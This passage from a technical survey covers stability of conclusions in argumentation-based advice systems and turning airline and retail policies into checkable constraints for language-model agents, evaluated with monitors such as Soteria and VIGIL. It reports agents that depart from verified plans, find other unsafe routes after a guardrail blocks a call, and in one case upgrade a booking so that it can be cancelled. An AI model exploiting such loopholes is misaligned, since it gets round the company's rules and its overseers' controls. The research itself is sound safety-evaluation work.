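Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, present a polynomial-time approximation instead. It tracks which of the four statuses each statement and rule could still have, and reports a conclusion as stable once only one remains. They proved that it is sound, but it is complete only for rule sets that meet certain conditions, so it can miss stability. At worst, somebody then has to answer a question that cannot change the conclusion. Wrongly reporting stability would end the questions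 too early and could produce the wrong advice. On the police rules, one check takes 1.7 milliseconds on average.

Odekerken and colleagues later measured how often the approximation misses stability. They drew 351 sets of answers at random from the list the police use. The approximation gave the wrong stability status for 69 of 1,689 outcomes, or about 4%. The error rate in actual use could be different because the answers did not come from real complaints.

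They also developed an exact method, which translates the rules into a logic program where further answers can be chosen freely, and uses the solver clingo to search for a stable model in which the conclusion has a different status. If there is none, the conclusion is stable. For the police rules, this took about 0.1 seconds on average, the same as the approximation. On artificial rule sets with 5,000 statements, the exact method took one second and the approximation took 82, even though the exact method solves a coNP-complete problem and the approximation runs in polynomial time. But when the rules had priorities, the exact method solved only 25 of the 75 cases of that size.

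To check relevance, their program proposes a set of answers and uses the solver to search for further answers that change the conclusion's status. If the solver finds some, the conclusion was also unstable after any smaller selection of these answers, so the program can exclude all such selections at once. For the police rules, checking one answer took 0.17 seconds on average and at most 4.8 seconds. On artificial rule sets with 150 statements, the program finished only 13 of 75 cases within ten minutes.

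The live system still uses a heuristic to find relevant questions, because the exact method did not exist when the developers built it. Odekerken notes that nobody has tested the heuristic's accuracy on other sets of rules.

### When the arguments themselves are uncertain

Other researchers study stability without modelling the internal structure of arguments. An incomplete argumentation framework is a diagram in which points are arguments and arrows are attacks between them, and some points or arrows may turn out not to exist. Mailly and Rossit extended stability to these frameworks in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020). Relevance can be easier to decide here than it is for rules. Under grounded semantics, relevance for accepting an argument is NP-complete according to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), while stability is coNP-complete, as it is for rules.

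But a diagram can obscure how one answer affects several arguments. Odekerken and colleagues give the example of a web shop that claims to be old, has a page on a review site and has few reviews. If its web address is new, the shop is suspect because it lied about its age. If not, it is suspect because an old shop should have more reviews. A new address would also explain the lack of reviews, so it defeats the second argument. "Suspect" is therefore stable, and the system does not need to ask when the address was registered.

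No single argument for "suspect" stays accepted under every possible answer. The incomplete framework also includes an impossible case, in which the recent registration defeats the argument about reviews but does not create the argument about lying. A check on the diagram alone therefore misses that the conclusion is stable. Like the approximation, the check can miss stability but does not wrongly report it, since Odekerken and colleagues prove that if an accepted argument is stable in the diagram, its conclusion is stable under the rules. There is no such guarantee for relevance, because a question can seem relevant in the diagram even though its answer cannot help.

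*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, published in May 2025, extends relevance from single arguments to sets of arguments. It determines the exact complexity for all the common ways of choosing arguments except grounded semantics, which the police use.

### A fact that is not on the list

Stability guarantees to a verifier that no further fact from a finite list will change a conclusion. Facts outside the list can matter just as much, but the guarantee does not cover them. The list plays much the same role as the schema in Cedar's analysis.

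"Deception" was stable for the shop that is not trusted, has unrealistically low prices and has an address similar to a popular shop's. An analyst might later learn that it is the popular shop's official outlet. This would explain both the address and the prices, but "outlet" is not on the list.

| Addition | Status of "deception" |
|---|---|
| Any remaining answer from the list | accepted |
| "Outlet", with the rules unchanged | accepted |
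| "Outlet" and the rule "outlet ⇒ no deception" | undecided |
| The same, with the new rule stronger than the others | rejected |
| "No deception", entered directly as a fact | rejected |

In the second row, the program keeps its conclusion because no rule mentions outlets. The proof of stability is still correct, but the rules no longer match what the analyst would decide. In the last row, the rules do mention the unlisted fact, and adding it overturns the conclusion without any change to the rules. The developers left this fact off the list because the system is meant to infer it rather than ask about it.

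In practice, human analysts agree with the system's advice on about 85% of the submitted complaints, according to Odekerken. One reason they disagree on the rest is that more information is available by the time an analyst decides. For example, the police may since have investigated the shop and classified it as fraudulent, which the person who filed the complaint could not have reported.

Stability also depends on known facts remaining true, because the definition only covers adding facts. If Ann's package arrives the next day, or she realises that she misread a question, a fact has to be removed. This limitation matters more for a robot. Suppose the alarm in room 12 sounds and a working sensor reports that no carer is there. The robot's permission to enter is then stable for that moment, but a carer may arrive a minute later. The list would need a separate entry for each moment, such as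 "carer at 3:01", and a finite list would cover only a limited period.

### Rules that change after the advice

New rules can overturn even stable conclusions. The police later extended their rules to cover attempted fraud, where a buyer realises in time that the seller will not deliver and so does not pay. Ann had not paid, which settled her case against her under the old rules, but her complaint may be worth accepting under the new ones. The developers found it hard to decide how the other exceptions should apply to attempted fraud, for instance whether the police should still reject a complaint from somebody who has not waited long enough.

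A conclusion that no added fact can change may still change when people add rules, just as uniform equivalence does not imply strong equivalence. If people can add any rule, no conclusion that depends on a rule is stable, because somebody can always add an equally strong rule for the opposite whose condition is already true. Only the known facts are certain to stay accepted. Some additions are harmless, like the weakening additions in ER-LTL. For example, a new rule with the condition "trusted" cannot affect a shop known not to be trusted, as long as no rule can derive "trusted".

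Odekerken and colleagues leave added rules to future work and ask whether the possible additions should be specific rules or general patterns. Their existing method can handle a finite list of specific rules with fixed priorities. We can include each possible rule from the start with an extra condition, such as "rule 44 is in force", and put that condition on the list of open facts. Adding the rule then means adding a fact, and deciding stability remains coNP-complete. General patterns are harder because they can produce rules that nobody has listed.

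In more recent research, *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) treats rules as well as facts as uncertain, and *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) considers incomplete information about priorities. Priorities can matter as much as the rules. In the outlet example, changing only the new rule's priority turned "undecided" into "rejected".

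## Customer-service agents: company policies turned into checkable constraints

The police system only gives advice, but a customer-service agent built on a language model can also act on a company's rules, for instance by cancelling a flight. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to look something up or change a record. Companies write their policies in ordinary English, so somebody has to turn the exceptions in them into constraints on these calls.

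*τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark that simulates this kind of work with a written policy, a set of tools and a customer. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in its successor, τ²-bench, require the agent to change the database and others require it to refuse. The agent succeeds only if the final database is correct and the agent's conduct meets a list of requirements in plain English.

### One cancellation rule

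Under the airline policy in τ-bench, customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business flights "can always be cancelled", but economy flights can be cancelled only if the customer bought travel insurance and "the condition is met". The policy text in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) also limits cancellation to whole trips that the customer has not flown. The agent has to enforce these rules because the booking system does not.

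We can treat "do not cancel" as the default and list what overrides it:

| Condition | Effect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent booking | allows cancellation | booking time, current time |
| Airline cancelled the flight | allows cancellation | flight status |
| Business class | allows cancellation | cabin class |
| Insured, with a covered reason | allows cancellation | insurance record, customer's reason |
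| Part of the trip already flown | forbids it again | status of every flight in the trip |

The constraint on tool calls is then

G(cancel → ¬flown ∧ (recent ∨ airlineCancelled ∨ business ∨ (insured ∧ covered)))

where every condition refers to the reservation in the cancel call. The formula is about as long as the rule, and Cedar could express it with four "permit" policies and one "forbid".

Writing the formula required two decisions about meaning. The formula forbids business customers from cancelling after flying the first leg, although they might expect to be able to if business flights can "always" be cancelled. "Covered" is harder to interpret because the rule doesn't explain the insurance condition. The reasons it tells agents to ask for are a change of plan, a cancellation by the airline, and "other reasons", so a record that contains only these categories cannot show that a customer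 was ill.

Such a condition is easy to lose. A prompt in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) restates the rule as a checklist and uses the flown check as a final veto, but the checklist accepts any economy customer who bought insurance. It also treats the customer's stated reason as proof that the airline cancelled the flight.

### Soteria: proving a plan before carrying it out

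In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft constraints from the policy and the tool descriptions. They then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause, correct it and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for τ²-bench's airline tasks, 33 for its retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon, which tests longer jobs with files and other software. They also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results, so the specification was not fixed before the experiment.

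The formulas are in ordinary first-order logic and describe sequences of tool calls. Before each cancel call, the agent must have looked up the same reservation and used a tool to confirm that no flight has been flown. The lookup must show business class or insurance, or another earlier call must show that the booking is recent or that the airline cancelled the flight. Exceptions therefore appear as alternatives joined by "or", as in our formula.

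Soteria checks a plan in four steps:

1. A language model writes the plan as a graph without loops. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results determine which step comes next.
2. The verifier follows every path through the graph, recording the calls and what the tool descriptions guarantee about their results.
3. At the end of each path, an automated program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that the recorded calls satisfy every formula. It also checks that each call meets its tool's requirements and that the plan cannot get stuck.
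4. If a proof fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times.

Suppose a plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age and cancels if the booking is less than 24 hours old. The plan doesn't check whether the flight has already been flown before cancelling, so Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tool. Once the plan includes the check, the proof covers every result the tools could return.

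The proof assumes that the tools behave as described. When a plan leaves a judgement to the language model, such as which flights to choose, the proof also assumes that the model's answer meets a stated condition. Soteria checks that condition at run time and stops if the model's answers keep failing it.

Since the agent may not follow its plan, a monitor evaluates the formulas before each call, using the calls made so far and the proposed one. If the call would violate a formula, the monitor blocks it, and the agent can check the plan for another route. A strict mode instead limits the agent to the calls in a fully verified plan, and no monitor checks the formulas.

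### What Soteria's results measure

The table shows results from one attempt at each of the 50 airline tasks. AgentSpec, a monitor with hand-written rules, did best of the three other guardrails that He and colleagues tested on these tasks.

| Model | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | The same, AgentSpec | The same, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
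|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 50% | 60% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 36% | 62% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 26% | 70% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |

With Soteria, no model violated any formula on any of the three benchmarks. But the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so this result shows only that the monitor works and doesn't test whether the formulas match the policy. The definition also puts the other systems at a disadvantage, because an agent that reads the flight dates itself and correctly concludes that nobody has flown still commits a violation if it did not call the checking tool. The increase in completed tasks, 10 to 24 percentage points over no guardrail, is a fairer measure of Soteria's benefit.

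Even that may vary from run to run. He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries. Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Most of the safety comes from the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, only 80% of GPT-5.4-mini's airline runs and 58% of Gemini's were free of violations, because agents still depart from proven plans. The proof is more useful for rules that require a later action, such as a Toolathlon rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can detect a missing read only at the end of the run, whereas the proof shows in advance that every path in the plan includes it.

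A plan may also help an agent recover when the monitor blocks a call. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's airline figures are far better, though the experiments are not directly comparable. But on Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of tasks without a guardrail and 19% with Soteria. Planning also takes a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn of an airline conversation, depending on the model.

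In one unguarded run, an agent exploited an exception by upgrading a reservation to business class and then cancelling it. The benchmark gave full credit, but He and colleagues regard the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their published formulas would accept it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and ran the flown check, because they require business class at some lookup before the cancellation but don't restrict how the reservation got that class.

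### VIGIL: checking the run so far

Soteria's developers spent hours reviewing formulas. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It studies agent "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools for jobs such as editing spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts constraints from a skill's written rules, using only actions, argument names and values that have appeared in the run. A conventional program then rejects any constraint that uses other terms and reports any rules that could not be translated.

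VIGIL has six ready-made forms of statement. One of them, "prec", allows an event only after another has happened. We could write the flown check as

prec(cancel ∧ reservation = x, checkNotFlown ∧ reservation = x ∧ output = "true")

where x ensures that the agent checked the reservation it is cancelling. A statement can only report violations and never grants permission, so an exception has to be part of the statement it limits. The language is therefore monotonic, like LTL.

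Stating the four grounds for cancellation requires an "or" between different kinds of events, which none of the ready-made forms provides. VIGIL's general form can express it with "not", "and" and "at some earlier point". But the published translation rules define shared variables such as x only for the ready-made forms, so the translator would have to write a separate statement for each reservation number in the run.

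VIGIL uses the solver Z3 to check whether the recorded events contradict a statement. If they do, the solver identifies the responsible call, and the system running the agent can block it. The events fix every value, so the solver only has to evaluate a formula on one finite trace. The verdict covers only that run and depends on a complete log and a correct translation.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs they had labelled by hand. It detected 69 of the 72 violations and raised false alarms on eight of the 80 harmless runs. A language model that read each whole run detected 48 violations and raised five false alarms. But Li and colleagues excluded runs where the rule was ambiguous or the log lacked the necessary evidence, so a phrase like "the condition is met" could cause more errors in practice. They also did not measure how many tasks agents still complete when VIGIL blocks their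 calls.

In one missed violation, a script deleted a file without first checking the archived copy, but the log recorded only that the agent ran the script. One false alarm came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a violation when the agent moved a single appointment.

Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average, of which translation took 4.05 and the solver 0.27.

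### How faithful the translations are

Neither study reports what share of the drafted constraints was correct. Dantas and colleagues found that at most about a third of translations were correct, but their measurement concerns a planning language rather than company policies. VIGIL's false alarms are indirect evidence of translation errors, since Li and colleagues attribute them to translations that were too broad or had the wrong temporal form. When they removed the structured intermediate format from the translation step, VIGIL detected 90.3% of violations instead of 95.8%, partly because the model more often turned rules about the order of actions into simple bans.

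In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a policy into a specification, then writes a checking program in Lean and a proof that the program matches the specification. One retail rule requires refunds to go back to the original payment source, and its checker runs before each call that cancels an order. As with Cedar and Catala, the proof doesn't cover the translation from English to the specification.

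Better tests could help find errors in that step. *MANTRA* (2026) uses manuals written for people to generate checks on whole sequences of tool calls. Unlike a test of the final answer, these checks can detect an agent that cancelled an unflown trip without first confirming that nobody had flown it.

### Keeping the defaults in s(CASP)

Instead of translating the exceptions away, we can keep the defaults and reason with them while the agent works. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, advocate this approach using s(CASP), a system for logic programs that starts from a question and works backwards through the relevant rules. We can write the airline rule as follows, where ":-" means "if" and R is a reservation:

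```
may_cancel(R) :- ground(R), not flown(R).
ground(R) :- recent(R).
ground(R) :- airline_cancelled(R).
ground(R) :- business(R).
ground(R) :- insured(R), covered(R).
```

To decide whether the agent may cancel a reservation, s(CASP) looks for a ground for cancellation and then tries to show that it cannot derive "flown". It returns the derivation as a justification and can translate it into English. For a refusal, it justifies the negated question, so an insured customer could learn that her reason was not covered. If s(CASP) may assume "covered", it can also answer that cancellation is allowed on that assumption, and the agent can then ask the customer whether the assumption holds.

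In some of the chatbots that Tudor and colleagues describe, a language model translates the user's words into facts and s(CASP) does the reasoning. That translation can be wrong, and an answer from s(CASP) applies only to the facts available at that moment. Nothing forces an agent to query s(CASP) before it cancels, so a company would still need a monitor that blocks the cancel call unless s(CASP) has approved it.

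### Three failures

The formula by He and colleagues allows a customer to cancel with insurance alone, but a plan in the same paper also requires a health or weather reason. τ²-bench may word the policy differently from τ-bench, but if the plan has the rule right, the formula is too permissive. An agent could then cancel for an insured customer who had just changed her mind, and both the verifier and the monitor would approve. The benchmark's scoring could reveal the mistake, because the final database would be wrong. If the formula had instead omitted the exception for flights cancelled by the airline, the agent would refuse entitled customers, and again no violation would be recorded. Soteria's guarantee doesn't cover either mistake, and VIGIL's verdicts depend on the translation in the same way.

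Suppose a customer has flown the first leg of her trip, but the airline's database has no record of it. Soteria allows a cancellation only if the check for flown flights returns a positive answer, so an agent that skips the check cannot cancel. But if the tool returns "true" whenever it finds no flown flight on file, the cancellation goes ahead. The guarantee then no longer applies, because the tool has not behaved as described.

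In VIGIL, the outcome depends on how the translator phrases the rule. The "prec" statement above blocks the call if the check is missing. A ban on cancel calls marked "flown = yes" would allow the call, because VIGIL treats a condition on a missing value as false. This is reasonable for the agent's own actions, which the log is supposed to record completely, but not for facts about the airline's flights. In s(CASP), a missing record satisfies "not flown(R)" and so permits the cancellation. If the rule uses "-flown(R)" instead, the cancellation requires evidence that the customer has not flown.

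Sometimes the fact is uncertain rather than missing, as when a classifier has to judge whether a customer's reason is covered. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability of a violation. In its example, an agent wants to send two messages to an outside service, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 45% and 25% of containing confidential information. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% would let the agent send both. But the probability that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The method does not assume independence, but it does assume that attackers cannot influence the classifier's errors, which is doubtful when a customer who wants a refund chooses what to say.

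Suppose the airline bans cancellations in the last two hours before departure after an agent has started a verified plan. The proof remains correct for the old formulas, but the plan may violate the new one. In Soteria's usual mode, the monitor can block the call if somebody has given it the new formula. Strict mode has no monitor, so the agent can follow the outdated plan to the end. If the airline instead adds bereavement as a ground for cancellation, old plans still comply, but an agent following them refuses customers who now qualify.

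VIGIL uses the amended text the next time it translates the policy. Li and colleagues suggest storing translations to save time, but an operator who does so has to replace the stored version after an amendment. With s(CASP), the new rule takes effect at the next question. The reported guarantees don't cover the amendment itself, because each applies only to the constraints in force at the time of the check.
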